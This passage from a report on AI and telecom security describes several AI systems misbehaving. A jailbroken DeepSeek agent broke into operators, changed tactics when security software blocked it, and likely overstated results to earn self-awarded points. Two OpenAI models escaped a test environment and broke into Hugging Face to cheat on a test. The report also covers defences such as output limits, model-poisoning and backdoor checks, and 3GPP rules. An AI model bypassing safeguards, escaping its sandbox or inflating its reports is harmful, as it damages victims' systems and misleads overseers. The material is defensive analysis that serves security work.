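The human operator prepared the campaign and set its direction. The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, inside custom software, with a jailbreak (text meant to disable a model's safeguards) of about 78,000 characters. The transcripts contain no refusals. During the campaign the operator, writing in Chinese, chose a range of network addresses to attack, put three internal machines off limits and asked about flaws on the agent's list. Other messages were as short as "Go on" or "Stop". Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, said the agent had not gone rogue and did what its operator had set it up to do, according to Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*.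 She also judged that it achieved more in two weeks than the operator could have without a team.

The agent carried out most of the remaining steps. It got in through a flaw in Cisco BroadWorks, a platform that telecom companies use to provide business telephone services. It then exploited a flaw in the web software Liferay, which gave it full control of a machine connected to several internal networks. It gained a second foothold through the application server JBoss. When security software blocked its attempt to exploit a Linux flaw, the agent changed its approach without instructions. It also wrote a replacement for a tool for carrying hidden traffic after the defences blocked the original.

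The evidence for what it obtained varies:

| Reported result | Basis |
|---|---|
| Dozens of sets of login credentials, private keys, and a healthcare organisation's directory of accounts | Session transcripts show the agent extracting them |
| Subscriber billing records | The agent reported reaching them |
| Millions of patient records, in a database that still had its default password | The agent reported reaching them; the number is Malbear's description |
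| About 80 backups from a monitoring system, covering customers whose networks the provider manages | Listed in the agent's reports |

The agent's reports deserve some suspicion because it had an incentive to overstate its successes. According to Știrile ProTV, it awarded itself up to 50 points for accessing a server and 2,000 for getting into the security platform, and had reached 3,725 when Pham found it. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Malbear's post doesn't say whether any victim confirmed the claims or how much data left the network. The post also doesn't say whether the agent breached all 13 organisations, so the evidence doesn't support Știrile ProTV's description of all of them as compromised. Malbear considers the activity consistent with an operator of Chinese origin and doesn't link it to a state.

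Cisco had already fixed the flaw that let the agent in. The public record of the flaw, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-20320* (2026), dates from 19 August 2026, and Cisco advises customers to upgrade to a fixed release. If the campaign ended shortly before Malbear found the folder in early November, the flaw had been public for about two months when the attack began. The other two flaws had catalogue numbers from 2020 and 2013.

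A busy team could understandably have left the BroadWorks flaw for later. It lets an outsider read files without logging in, but not change them or stop the service, and its severity score is 7.5 out of 10, below the 9 at which flaws count as critical. Many companies prioritize flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to be used by attackers. CISA added this one on 10 November, 83 days after publication and two days after Malbear's post. US federal agencies had until 24 November to install the fix, according to Amar Ujala's *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट* (2026). A telecom company following the same list would have patched the flaw after the intruder had left.

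Faster patching, changed default passwords and fewer machines that connect several internal networks would each have made the campaign harder. These measures are not specific to AI, but the agent's persistence changes how defenders should treat a blocked attack. An agent can try another route within minutes, so defenders should investigate an attack even after blocking it. Malbear also advises companies to watch internal traffic for hidden connections, and to assume that an intruder already controls any internet-facing copy of JBoss Application Server 6, which no longer receives updates.

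### Nokia's threat report for 2026

Surveys give a broader but less precise picture than the Snowball case. The equipment maker Nokia (2026) released its twelfth annual Threat Intelligence Report on 3 December 2026. The report combines Nokia's own traffic and incident data with ten interviews and a survey of 104 telecom security and network professionals, carried out between June and August. Nokia sells security products to operators, including the ones that supplied some of the data, so it benefits if readers conclude that operators are unprepared.

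The report lists 35 significant incidents against operators and their suppliers in 2026. In some, intruders entered through the signalling connections between operators or through unknown flaws in firewalls and routers. In others, they talked help-desk staff into giving them access and then stole subscriber data in bulk. Totals like this depend heavily on what counts as significant. Voice&Data's *Cyberattacks on telecom networks surge in 2025* reports that the security firm Cyble counted 444 telecom-related incidents in 2025, including 90 ransomware attacks.

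In Nokia's survey, 58% of operators needed a week or more to contain and recover from their most damaging incident of the past year, and fewer than one in five recovered within three days. With 104 respondents, the 58% figure would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points even if Nokia had chosen them at random. Nearly every operator surveyed faced ransomware, phishing and denial-of-service attacks (which flood a service with traffic).

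The number of published vulnerabilities has grown much faster than the number that attackers are known to use:

| 1 January to 22 November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability records published | 42,161 | 102,479 | +143% |
| Vulnerabilities CISA added to its list of those in use | 224 | 306 | +37% |

About 314 new vulnerability records were published each day in 2026, but CISA added only about one flaw a day to its list. For every 1,000 records published, CISA added 5.3 flaws in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026. Many of the newly discovered flaws may be hard to exploit or of little interest to attackers, or attackers may not have used them yet. Operators still have to sort through all of the records. Of those surveyed, 49% named patching, configuration and firmware management for older and edge systems as their weakest control.

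Nokia also found that 73% of security leaders at telecom companies worry a great deal about the effects of AI and quantum computing, while 39% feel prepared. These figures combine two technologies, so they don't measure concern or preparedness about AI alone. Someone who worries about quantum computers breaking encryption but thinks little about AI could give the same answers. Nokia adds that the gap is driving investment, with 68% calling threat analytics based on AI or machine learning a top priority. The share was above 70% a year earlier, according to TelecomTV's *Nokia report reveals alarming extent of telco cybersecurity threats* (2025), so the two surveys show no increase.

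Nokia claims in the headline of its press release that AI agents are "now instigating network attacks", and supports this with well-publicised incidents in which AI systems escaped from isolated environments and broke into another company's live systems. That description fits a case discussed by McKerchar in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*. Two OpenAI models, with their safeguards relaxed for a test of hacking ability, got out of a research environment and broke into Hugging Face, which is a site for sharing AI models and not a telecom operator, in order to cheat on the test.

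The release doesn't attribute any of the 35 telecom incidents to AI or connect the recovery times with it. It links AI to the growth in vulnerability records but doesn't estimate how many of them AI helped to find. Nokia counts more than two dozen botnets competing for a pool of hijacked devices that grows by about 48,000 a day. AI companies indirectly help to fund these botnets through demand for home internet addresses that traffic can pass through. The report is good evidence that operators are under heavy attack and recover slowly, but much weaker evidence that AI is the reason.

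### Salt Typhoon as a comparison

The Salt Typhoon intrusion, which AT&T and Ericsson cite as grounds for zero trust, became public in 2024. The group behind it breached several large American operators, and in some cases such intruders reached subscriber data and lawful interception platforms, the systems an operator uses to carry out authorised wiretaps. With access to those platforms, a foreign state could learn whom the authorities are watching. According to Cyble, as reported by Voice&Data, the intruders stole call records and aimed to conduct long-term surveillance. In Nokia's 2025 report, the security chief of a large North American operator called Salt Typhoon "a big investment" that took six to nine months, apparently referring to the operator's response.

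This kind of espionage also affected operators outside the United States. A different Chinese group, UNC3886, breached all four of Singapore's major operators in 2025, according to *Chinese cyber-spies breached all of Singapore's telcos* (Cimpanu, 2026).

TelecomTV and Voice&Data attribute no part of Salt Typhoon to AI. TelecomTV, citing Nokia, describes intruders who hid by abusing trusted tools (known as "living off the land"), unpatched devices and configuration mistakes. In Nokia's 2025 survey, 63% of operators had faced living-off-the-land attacks at least once in the previous year. TeamT5 found that other groups affiliated with the Chinese government now use AI, but its findings aren't evidence about Salt Typhoon.

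The lack of evidence is hard to interpret, because a victim rarely sees which tools an intruder used to prepare an attack. If someone asks a model to write a script and then runs it, the operator's logs contain only the script's actions. Malbear could describe the agent in Snowball because whoever ran it had left the transcripts in the open. More careful attackers may use AI as heavily without anyone finding out.

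On the public evidence, the most serious known intrusions into operators didn't depend on AI. Snowball's agent relied on much the same weaknesses and also reached subscriber data, if its reports are accurate. It was far less discreet, setting off security software at least twice, and nothing suggests that it reached an interception platform. It also didn't need an especially strong model, since The Business Times reports that hackers prefer DeepSeek for its low cost and weak safeguards. It is worrying that the agent may have been run by a single person who checked in from time to time, whereas the other intrusions were the work of a state-backed group with the resources to stay hidden in several operators at once.

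### How operators use AI for defence

An operator can use the same models to find flaws in its own software before an attacker does. Telenor's tests of the most advanced models, described earlier, serve this purpose. The operator has an advantage over an outsider because it can give the model its source code, internal documentation and a safe copy of the system to test. This advantage is much smaller for software it has bought. Telenor could not review the source code of a product like BroadWorks unless the supplier provided it, which helps explain why it also asks suppliers for early warning of vulnerabilities.

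Operators still have to repair the flaws that a model finds. If a model adds 200 genuine flaws to a team's list and the team can repair 20 a month, repairing them takes ten months, and anyone who copies the list in that time learns where the network is vulnerable. Access to the best models can also be uncertain. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign companies from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic complied by shutting off access for everyone, according to Hindustan Times. A European operator that had built its code review around those models would have had to stop the reviews or switch to another model.

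To detect false base stations, an operator can compare phones' measurement reports with its own list of cells and their locations. If phones in a city square report a cell that stands 40 kilometres away, a simple rule is enough to raise an alarm. A more careful attacker copies the identity of a genuine cell nearby. A learned model can then compare the reports with what phones usually receive at that spot. If the cell normally arrives at about −95 dBm and several phones suddenly report −60 dBm, another transmitter may be using its identity. A repaired antenna may also explain the change, so the model needs maintenance records as input. An attacker can try to evade the model, for example by raising the transmitter's power slowly.

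Anomaly detection applies the same idea to the rest of the network. The model learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. This helps against intruders who "live off the land", meaning they use the administrator's own tools, which don't appear on a list of known malicious programs. A model might flag an account that usually logs in to five routers a day and has just logged in to 200. Nokia (2026) sells agents that it says identify previously unknown attacks and reason through complex anomalies, and it puts the typical productivity gain at 60% to 80%. Productivity measures staff time, so the figure doesn't show how many attacks the agents would catch or miss.

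The best argument for automating part of the defence is that many attacks are very short. In Nokia's 2026 data, half of the denial-of-service attacks ordered through botnets lasted no more than 60 seconds, so most would be over before an engineer who needs two minutes to open an alert had seen it. On one network, 95% of these attacks came from the operator's own subscribers and went outwards, so a detector that watched only incoming traffic would have missed nearly all of them. The operator stopped practically none of these outgoing attacks.

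#### The cost of false alarms

A detector that is right 99% of the time on normal activity can still be useless because it raises too many false alarms. If it makes one decision per second for each cell, a 1% false alarm rate produces 864 false alarms per cell per day. At one minute per alarm, checking those from a single cell would take more than 14 hours.

Because real attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber true ones. Suppose the operator has 1,000 cells, and once a day a false base station runs for ten minutes near one of them. A detector that catches 95% of the attack's 600 seconds raises 570 true alarms and about 864,000 false ones each day, so about one alarm in 1,500 is real. Improving the detection rate from 95% to 100% would add 30 true alarms without reducing the number of false ones.

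The operator could instead wait for five alarms in a row from the same cell. If false alarms were independent, five in a row would have a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, and the 1,000 cells together would produce such a run about once every 116 days. But false alarms in a network tend to cluster. A concert, for example, can keep setting off the alarm for two hours. Waiting also delays the response by five seconds, and an attack may last only 60.

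Combining the detector with a source of information that fails for different reasons helps more. The operator can check its event calendar for the cause of a crowd and its maintenance log for the cause of a stronger signal. The automatic response should also do little harm when an alarm is false. If each alarm only makes the system keep more detailed records for a minute, 864 false alarms a day use some extra storage, but if each one shuts down the cell for a minute, they could keep it out of service for more than half the day.

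## How operators can secure their models

No operator can afford every defence described so far, and several work only partly, so operators have to prioritise. Ericsson argued in 2024 that they should start with ordinary security measures: authentication, access permissions, protection against tampering, monitoring and audits. Defences specific to machine learning, such as adversarial training, would come later.

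### Why ordinary controls come first

Many attacks on models need access that operators can deny with ordinary controls. For example, read-only access to the controller's storage would have stopped the malicious xApps that misled the interference detectors, while adversarial training only made the attack harder.

Defences for learned models are still immature. Ericsson wrote in 2024 that their suitability for each use still needed investigation. A 2026 paper by AT&T and Ericsson describes AI security as still at an early stage, whereas protections for open interfaces are already mature. The paper recommends strong access and monitoring controls as the first line of defence while better techniques develop.

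Restricting access doesn't stop every attack. A phone is authorized to use the connection that carries its reports, and so was the rogue cell that Aizikovich and colleagues tested. The operator can't block these connections without losing measurements its models depend on. A jammer doesn't need a connection, so the operator has no access to revoke.

The next priority should be limits on what a model's output can do, because they work the same way whether a bad decision comes from a phone, a supplier or an honest mistake. Operators should then add monitoring and a way to undo changes, followed by model-specific defences. Some models justify a different order. For example, a detector of false base stations needs protection against evasion from the start, because its input comes from signals that attackers transmit.

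### An energy-saving application from purchase to retirement

An operator might buy an rApp that switches off a 5G cell when the 4G cells at the same site can carry its traffic. *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints*, by Reiss, Catalan-Cid and colleagues, describes a model that does this, built from a month of a European operator's data on 70 5G cells. Every 15 minutes, the model uses the recent load on a 5G cell and its 4G neighbours to estimate the probability that the 5G cell has to stay on. If the probability is below a threshold, the cell can be switched off.

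Rimedo Labs' commercial *Cell ON/OFF Switching rApp* switches a cell off only when it is empty, after a separate traffic-steering application has moved its users to the cells that provide basic coverage. The rApp switches the cell back on if the coverage cells approach congestion.

| Stage | Control | Who is responsible | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Record of the model, its data, its permissions and the applications it relies on | Operator | A forgotten rApp keeps the right to switch cells off |
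| Risk assessment | Ranking of possible errors and attacks by damage | Operator, using the supplier's threat analysis | Money goes to the wrong defence |
| Supplier evidence | Component list, origin of training data, test results and known flaws | Supplier provides it, operator checks it | A vulnerable library or a tampered model enters the network |
| Integrity checks | Signed model files, read-only load data, comparison with a second measurement | Operator, with the controller's supplier | Someone swaps the model or falsifies the load |
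| Separate test network | Replay of busy days, faults and attacks | Operator tests, supplier repairs | The model fails in conditions missing from its training |
| Staged release | Logging only, then a few cells, then the rest | Operator | One bad version affects the whole network |
| Monitoring | Alarms on inputs, decisions and service quality | Operator, or supplier if it hosts the rApp | The model gets worse unnoticed |
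| Rollback | Tested earlier version and fixed rules, ready to run | Operator, with files from the supplier | Customers wait while engineers repair a model |
| Deletion | Removal of credentials, models and data | Operator and supplier | An old account or model copy remains usable |

#### Before the purchase

Ericsson's *Securing AI in mobile networks*, published in February 2026, begins with identifying assets, then moves to threat analysis and continuous risk assessment. The inventory for this rApp should include the traffic-steering application, because without it the rApp can't empty a cell.

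The risk assessment has to compare two errors with very different consequences. Reiss and colleagues estimate that a 5G cell uses 133 watt-hours in 15 minutes even without traffic, so every hour that a cell stays on unnecessarily wastes about 0.53 kilowatt-hours, or 5 cents at their electricity price. Wrongly switching a cell off can slow down service for everyone nearby or, if nothing else covers the area, prevent an emergency call.

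For an rApp that switches off cells with low load, the operator should worry most about load figures that are falsely low. A phone can raise a cell's load by generating traffic but can't easily lower it, because the base station measures the load itself. An attacker is more likely to get a cell switched off through a compromised base station, an application with permission to rewrite the load data, or a backdoor planted by a supplier. The operator should therefore spend money on storage permissions and supplier checks before defences against malicious phones.

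AT&T and Ericsson describe a routine for obtaining security evidence from suppliers. The supplier scans its software before release and lists any unrepaired flaws in the release notes, with measures the operator can take in the meantime. The operator then runs its own scans, expecting to find only the flaws in the notes, and reports any others to the supplier. The February article also calls for a bill of materials for AI. If a flaw becomes public, the operator can use this list to check quickly whether the rApp contains the affected component.

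Gajjar and colleagues point out that dormant malicious code and outdated libraries often pass the checks made when an application joins a controller. Most controllers also don't monitor how an application behaves afterwards. A software scan won't find a learned backdoor either, because the backdoor is in the model's parameters, not its code.

#### Before the release

The controller should verify the model's signature every time it loads the file, and give the rApp only the permissions it needs. The rApp should be able to read load data but not write it. The operator can also check a cell's reported load against the traffic on the link that connects the site to the core network. If a cell reports 5% load while its link carries as much traffic as on a normal busy evening, the rApp shouldn't switch the cell off.

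If several operators or suppliers train the model together, they also need robust aggregation. Differential privacy matters less here than for a model trained on individual journeys, because this model uses cell totals. A version with a language-model agent would also need narrow permissions for that agent.

A model that performs safely in tests on normal traffic can still fail under heavy traffic. Dharmendra Kumar (2026), in *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO*, trained several energy-saving controllers in a simulation of seven cells. A controller trained only on normal traffic used 56.7% less energy than keeping every cell on, and broke the service limits 0.04% of the time. Under heavy, bursty traffic, it broke them 47.4% of the time. Operators should therefore use the test network to recreate concerts, failed neighbouring cells and kinds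 of overload that the supplier did not train for. Every retrained version needs the same tests, which is one reason that Ericsson's *MLSecOps* favours automating security checks throughout a model's life.

In a staged release, the rApp first records what it would have done without switching anything. It then controls a few cells. If it controls 7 of the 70 cells for a week, the operator can examine 4,704 decisions before the rApp controls the other 63.

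*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes a procedure for replacing a model. The old and new versions process the same sample of cases, and the new one advances only after enough of the correct answers are known to compare the two. If those answers don't arrive by a deadline, the system restores the old model and alerts staff.

The same paper warns against rejecting a new model merely because it often disagrees with the old one, since it should disagree if traffic has really changed. The proposed alarm also requires the new model's answers to have collapsed, for example to "off" for every cell, while the old model's answers still vary. A staged release can still miss a backdoor, since the attacker can wait until the rApp controls every cell before using the trigger.

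#### Rollback and retirement

To roll back to an old model, the operator needs the model file, its settings and the version of the input data it was built to use, and should practise the switch. If the new model was poisoned, the old one helps only if its training ended before the poisoning began. Rollback may not help at all in an evasion attack, because the old model would receive the same false load data.

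When the operator retires the rApp, it should first withdraw the rApp's permission to switch cells off, then delete credentials, training data and model copies, including those held by the supplier. An attacker could use a leftover model to prepare an attack on its successor, which may have the same design. Ericsson's 2024 paper recommends setting storage periods and conditions for deletion in a retention policy. The operator may still need to keep the decision logs to investigate a later complaint.

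### Limits outside the model

A hard limit is a rule that the network enforces on every command, whatever the model predicts. For example, an area must keep a minimum number of cells on, and no application may switch off the last cell that provides emergency service. The network has to enforce the limit outside the rApp, and the rApp must not be able to change it.

Operators can limit how many cells a model may switch off, which can prevent a shortage even if they don't detect an attack. For example, a network might have six capacity cells that can each carry 100 megabits per second, in an area where coverage cells can carry another 200 in total. At a busy hour, customers need 600. If an attacker makes the model switch off all six capacity cells, 400 megabits per second of demand goes unserved. If the operator allows at most one of the six to be off during the day, at least 700 megabits per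 second of capacity remains, which is enough to meet demand.

In Gajjar and colleagues' test of a power-saving rApp, the attack switched off two cells, and the same limit would have kept one of them on.

#### Checking each command

*Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a more elaborate check that gives each command a risk score. The score depends on how much of the network the command affects, what it does, which service is at risk, how independently the application acts, how easily the operator can reverse the command, and whether it follows a suspicious pattern, such as switching the same cell on and off. The system logs low-scoring commands and lets them through. Higher scores lead to a check against fixed bounds, then to an independent validator, and finally to a vote among several validators.

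In Sharma's example, an rApp tries to switch off a cell with no traffic. The cell is the only one providing emergency service in its area, so the command scores 13, just enough to trigger a vote. One validator approves the command because the load is zero. The other two check coverage and reject it, so the system blocks the command.

A validator that relies on the same load figure as the model would still approve the model's decision if an attacker falsified that figure. A limit on the model's actions protects against false input only if it uses other information, such as the time of day, the map of cells or the list of emergency sites. For example, if the rule were "keep at least five cells on when load is high", an attacker could defeat both the rule and the model by falsely reporting a low load.

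An operator would need to adjust Sharma's design before using it. With the default weights, switching off even one ordinary broadband cell scores about 10, so each routine decision would need an independent validator. The bounds check also passes commands with no defined bound, whereas a cautious operator would block them. Sharma reports no experiments and recommends a logging-only period to set the thresholds.

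When a controller has to act, it needs a replacement for any command that is blocked. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that first corrects any action that breaks a simple rule, such as a resource budget. If the corrected action still looks risky for service quality, the system replaces it with an earlier decision that worked in similar conditions. But false input could also make the system pick an earlier decision that doesn't suit the real conditions.

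#### What the limits cost

If the limit on the six cells keeps two of them on for 12 hours a day when the rApp would have switched them off, that uses 24 × 0.532 = 12.8 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs about €1.21. At the same rate, a network of 5,000 cells would use about 3.9 gigawatt-hours a year, costing €370,000. The operator can reduce the cost by setting a looser limit at night, when Reiss and colleagues' model made about 70% of its switch-off decisions.

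Making the model itself more cautious also reduces energy savings. Reiss and colleagues let the operator set an outage tolerance, the share of cases in which the model may switch off a cell that should stay on. With a service target of 5 megabits per second, they estimate that 5,000 cells would save 16.5 gigawatt-hours a year at a tolerance of 10%, and 11.1 at 3%. The financial benefit drops from €1.67 million to €1.06 million. The loss of energy savings may be smaller, because the switch-off times they report (71% of the week at 10% tolerance and 58% at 3%) imply a drop only to about 13.5 gigawatt-hours. These savings are upper bounds, since they leave out the extra power that 4G cells use when they take over the traffic.

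A lower tolerance reduces the model's ordinary errors, but an attacker who can falsify the input can still make the model cross the stricter threshold. The operator therefore needs the hard limit even when the tolerance is low, because the limit still works after the model crosses the threshold.

### Falling back to fixed rules

When the operator stops trusting the model, a simple rule can take over, such as "switch off below 20% load". A version with hysteresis uses separate thresholds for switching off and on, say 20% and 35%, so that a cell near one threshold doesn't keep changing state. Dharmendra Kumar compared both kinds of rule with a learned controller that had explicit service limits and had trained on normal and heavy traffic. The table gives the energy saved compared with leaving every cell on:

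| Controller | Normal traffic | Heavy traffic | Heavy traffic of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold | 57.0% | 9.7% | 26.4% |
| Threshold with hysteresis | 58.6% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Learned controller | 41.4% | 10.5% | 22.9% |

The learned controller, the simple threshold and the rule with hysteresis each broke the service limits less than 1% of the time. The simple threshold changed cell states most often, more than twice as often as the learned controller in normal traffic, and the rule with hysteresis changed them least. On these figures, an operator would lose little by falling back to a rule and would save more energy in normal traffic, although Dharmendra Kumar presents the learned controller as the best balance. The simulation used simplified traffic and radio conditions, so the learned controller might compare better in a real network.

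If the load data itself is suspect, the safe fallback is to turn on every cell, since a load-based rule would depend on the same data. For 70 cells that would otherwise have been off 71% of the time, this uses about 635 extra kilowatt-hours a day, worth roughly €60. Because the cost is so low, the operator can accept many false alarms from a detector that can only turn cells on.

The fallback also has to work if the rApp crashes while cells are switched off. The operator can make every switch-off command expire after 15 minutes unless the rApp renews it, so that the cells come back on automatically after a crash.

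### The energy cost of a defence

Defences also use energy, and protecting an energy-saving model could in principle use more than the model saves. In an August 2026 study, Losada and colleagues measured the energy used by the defence described earlier, in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote. They ran the experiments on desktop computers, used photographs instead of cellular data, and poisoned between 5% and 40% of the training set.

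With 15 parts, the attacker's targeted errors stayed below 1% when up to 15% of the data was poisoned, but reached 28% when 40% was poisoned. The amount of poisoned data had no clear effect on energy use, but using 500 parts instead of 15 increased it by over 200 watt-hours, or more than 10%. Accuracy was about 80% with 15 parts but only about 50% with 500, so using 500 parts was worse for most purposes.

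The study compares two settings of a single defence, but doesn't compare defended with undefended training, so it doesn't show how much energy the defence adds in total. The 200 watt-hour difference between the settings would power one idle 5G cell for about 23 minutes. The full run used roughly 2 kilowatt-hours, as much as one cell saves in four hours of sleep. Training a small energy-saving model with this defence probably uses a negligible amount of energy, but running many large models continuously could use far more.

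Losada and colleagues also warn that power consumption can reveal which defence is in use. An attacker who recognises the defence's pattern of energy use could switch to an attack that it doesn't stop.

### Defences that fit the deadline

Time limits rule out more defences than energy use does. Dharmendra Kumar's small controller takes 0.74 milliseconds to decide for one cell. Running fifteen such models one after another would take 11.1 milliseconds, which is too long for the fastest control loop on a near-real-time RIC, with its limit of 10 milliseconds. Running them in parallel would be faster but would need more hardware. The energy-saving rApp has 15 minutes to decide, so it can take a vote among models, compare measurements from several sources and even wait for an engineer.

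Losada and colleagues note that defences fast enough for O-RAN's deadlines are scarce. Gajjar and colleagues tested adversarial training and distillation partly because neither slows the finished model. Input checks are harder to fit within those deadlines. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) proposes an xApp that checks sequences of measurements for signs of tampering before other applications use them. The operator decides which applications must wait for verified data and which may read raw data because they can't wait.

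The fastest applications would then work with the least protected data, so they need simple output limits more than other applications do. Sharma's version for the near-real-time RIC compares each command with a list of limits prepared in advance and passes unfamiliar commands to the slower controller for a full check. Sharma's version looks for suspicious patterns only after the command has run. A steering application could use the list to reject handovers to a closed cell immediately, while a slower program looks for phones that keep moving back and forth between cells.

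### Telling an attack from a change in traffic

Models also get worse without any attacker, because customers buy new phones, a factory closes or the operator adds a frequency band. Engineers call such changes drift. Sometimes only the inputs change, as when traffic doubles in summer. At other times, the right answer for the same input changes. For example, after an upgrade to the 4G cells, the operator could safely switch off the 5G cell at a load that used to require it.

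Drift detectors don't reveal whether an attacker caused a change. The detectors in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) flag any change large enough to call for retraining. This is reasonable for maintaining a model, but dangerous if retraining starts automatically. An attacker who falsifies the load for long enough could trigger retraining, and the operator would then train the next model on the false data.

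*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* puts a data quality check before the drift detectors. Without this check, corrupted data gets into the detectors' memory and their alarms continue even after a rollback. Resetting the detectors doesn't help while the bad data keeps arriving.

If the reported load at one site drops by 40% overnight and traffic on the site's link drops as well, customers have probably left, perhaps for the school holidays. If the link is as busy as before, the load figure is wrong, and the operator should keep the cells on and look for a fault or an intruder. Comparing the two figures doesn't work if the attacker controls both. It is also weak against slow attacks, since a false reduction of 1% a week can fall within the normal difference between them. AT&T and Ericsson say that attacks on models are hard to detect because the models keep changing as they train on new data.

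### When to retrain

If the operator retrains the model too rarely, it no longer reflects current traffic. But each retraining takes computing time, requires new tests and gives attackers another chance to poison the training data.

Reiss and colleagues trained their model on two weeks of data, set its threshold on the third week and tested it on the fourth. By then it already slightly exceeded the permitted outage level in several cases. They suggest recalibrating the threshold every week and retraining only when the traffic has drifted or the inputs change. Recalibration is also safer than retraining, because false data from one week can make the threshold too loose or too strict but can't add a new backdoor to the model's parameters.

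Retraining only when a detector finds drift can save work. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tested this on forecasts of computing capacity and needed half as many retrainings as a monthly schedule. Accuracy also improved on several machines, but on one the monthly schedule was substantially more accurate. *ADORN* (2026) used reinforcement learning to decide when to retrain models in Open RAN. The learned policy eventually retrained one to three times per episode. A policy that always retrained did so eight times per episode and was somewhat more accurate.

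According to *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), few studies of network prediction deal with drift or retraining, and those that do mostly use a single testbed or a narrow range of devices. Operators therefore have little evidence for choosing a maintenance schedule. An operator could start by recalibrating its model weekly, investigating when a drift alarm goes off, and retraining only after someone has checked the new data.

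### Dividing responsibility among vendors

In a 2024 paper, Ericsson makes software suppliers responsible for the security and quality of their products, and operators responsible for configuring those products and running the network every day. This division works well for a single product, but the energy-saving rApp depends on several. The rApp, the traffic-steering application, the base station and the controller may each come from a different company.

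Suppose a cell is switched off while ten customers are still using it. The rApp had sent the steering application a request to move them, but the steering application moved only some, and the base station wrongly reported that the cell was empty. Each supplier can point to an error by one of the others. The operator should therefore keep its own record of every request and reply, and name one person who is responsible for the result and can stop the rApp without asking a supplier.

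A supplier that hosts an operator's applications can take over patching and much of the monitoring. Ericsson, for example, now offers rApps as a service from Amazon's cloud. The service keeps each operator's data separate, logs automated actions and includes approval steps for riskier ones. The operator should still keep the hard limits on these actions in its own network, where an error or intrusion at the supplier can't change them.

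The contract also has to cover retraining. A retrained model can behave differently even if its code hasn't changed, so the operator should require notice of each new model and time to test it. For an urgent security fix, the operator can shorten the test and run the rApp on fewer cells, or use fixed rules until the new model is ready.

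## What 3GPP has specified and is studying

If an operator buys the function that trains a model from one supplier and the function that runs it from another, the two products need a common way to check who may have the model. By 2023, 3GPP had worked out how a function should obtain permission to fetch a model or use another function for training, and when to encrypt a stored model. Its security rules for analytics don't require anyone to test a model against altered inputs or to inspect a federated-learning update. Ericsson's 2024 statement that 3GPP specifies no security controls specific to AI is therefore right about attacks on how a model learns or decides, but too broad for access to models. The judgment about access partly depends on what counts as "specific to AI", because those controls use ordinary tokens and encryption.

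### What the Release 18 studies found

The network automation study, TR 33.738, covers the NWDAF. "TR" marks a technical report, and the first page of 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (2023) tells suppliers not to implement it. It examined six issues, and 3GPP took three of them forward into work on binding text:

| Issue | Main threat | Binding work in Release 18 |
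|---|---|---|
| Data and analytics shared with a roaming partner | The partner learns more about subscribers or the network than agreed | Yes |
| Membership of a federated-learning group | An unauthorised server exploits members' data, or an unauthorised member harms the model | Yes |
| Storage and sharing of models | A function fetches a model it has no right to, or a compromised store leaks it | Yes |
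| Core functions that behave abnormally | A trusted function floods others with requests or sends wrong messages | No |
| Recognising applications from user traffic | The NWDAF collects sensitive data | No |
| Detecting cyberattacks with the NWDAF | A fraudulent relay alters a phone's messages, or an attacker floods the network | No |

For roaming, the NWDAF that responds to the other operator controls how much detail it reveals. If a home operator asks how busy the network is where its customers are travelling, the local operator's NWDAF could return "high" instead of the load of each cell. The study leaves the method of hiding details to the supplier.

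3GPP dropped the last two issues partly because the proposed solutions were weak. The solution for application data let the application's provider, but not the operator, decide what to withhold from the NWDAF. The solution for cyberattacks included no evidence of how often it would raise false alarms, and according to the study, an administrator might respond to a false alarm by making the network less secure.

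Abnormal core functions matter most for the attacks described earlier, because they are already authorised. According to the study, a function with corrupted data or a wrong configuration should no longer be trusted, even if it has passed every identity check. Its examples of abnormal behaviour include repeated attempts to use forbidden services. 3GPP nevertheless did not pursue binding work on the issue in Release 18.

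3GPP has since returned to part of the idea. Its *Tdoc List* (2026) records that the security group approved text for a new specification on security events, TS 33.502, at a meeting in February. Eight large operators, including Vodafone, Verizon and China Mobile, proposed text on detecting unexpected patterns of communication between core functions. An NWDAF might trigger such an event by contacting functions it had never used before, but it would not do so by sending a poisoned update to the usual server at the usual time.

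Two other Release 18 studies deal with models outside the NWDAF. TR 33.877 covers models in the radio access network, where a compromised base station can send its neighbour a false load forecast even if the link between them is encrypted. TR 33.898 covers AI-based services, in which the core network may help an outside application choose phones for federated learning. The privacy concerns that Sarikaya and Schott raise about locations and consent are relevant here, since a list of suitable phones can also reveal something about their owners.

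### Binding rules for the data that models use

3GPP's main security specification for 5G is TS 33.501, *Security architecture and procedures for 5G System*. Annex X contains the rules for network automation and uses the binding word "shall". Most of the annex's procedures depend on the network repository function (NRF), a directory of the core's functions that also issues access tokens.

An NWDAF often collects data through an intermediary, the data collection coordination function (DCCF), so that several functions that need the same data don't all have to request it separately. Suppose an NWDAF wants session records to forecast congestion. The procedure is as follows:

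1. The NWDAF asks the NRF for a token to use the DCCF.
2. It sends its request to the DCCF with the token and a separate credential that proves its own identity.
3. The DCCF checks the token and works out which function holds the session records.
4. The DCCF asks the NRF for a second token, passing on the NWDAF's credential.
5. The NRF checks that the NWDAF may have the records and that the DCCF may request them on its behalf. The second token names both.
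6. The function that holds the records checks the token and the NWDAF's credential, then sends the records to the DCCF, which forwards them.

If the second token named only the DCCF, an NWDAF with no right to session records could get them by asking the DCCF, which has that right. This is the "confused deputy" problem that also affects language-model agents. The protection is weaker with an NRF from Release 16 or earlier, which doesn't check whether the DCCF is authorised, so a newer data source has to make that check itself.

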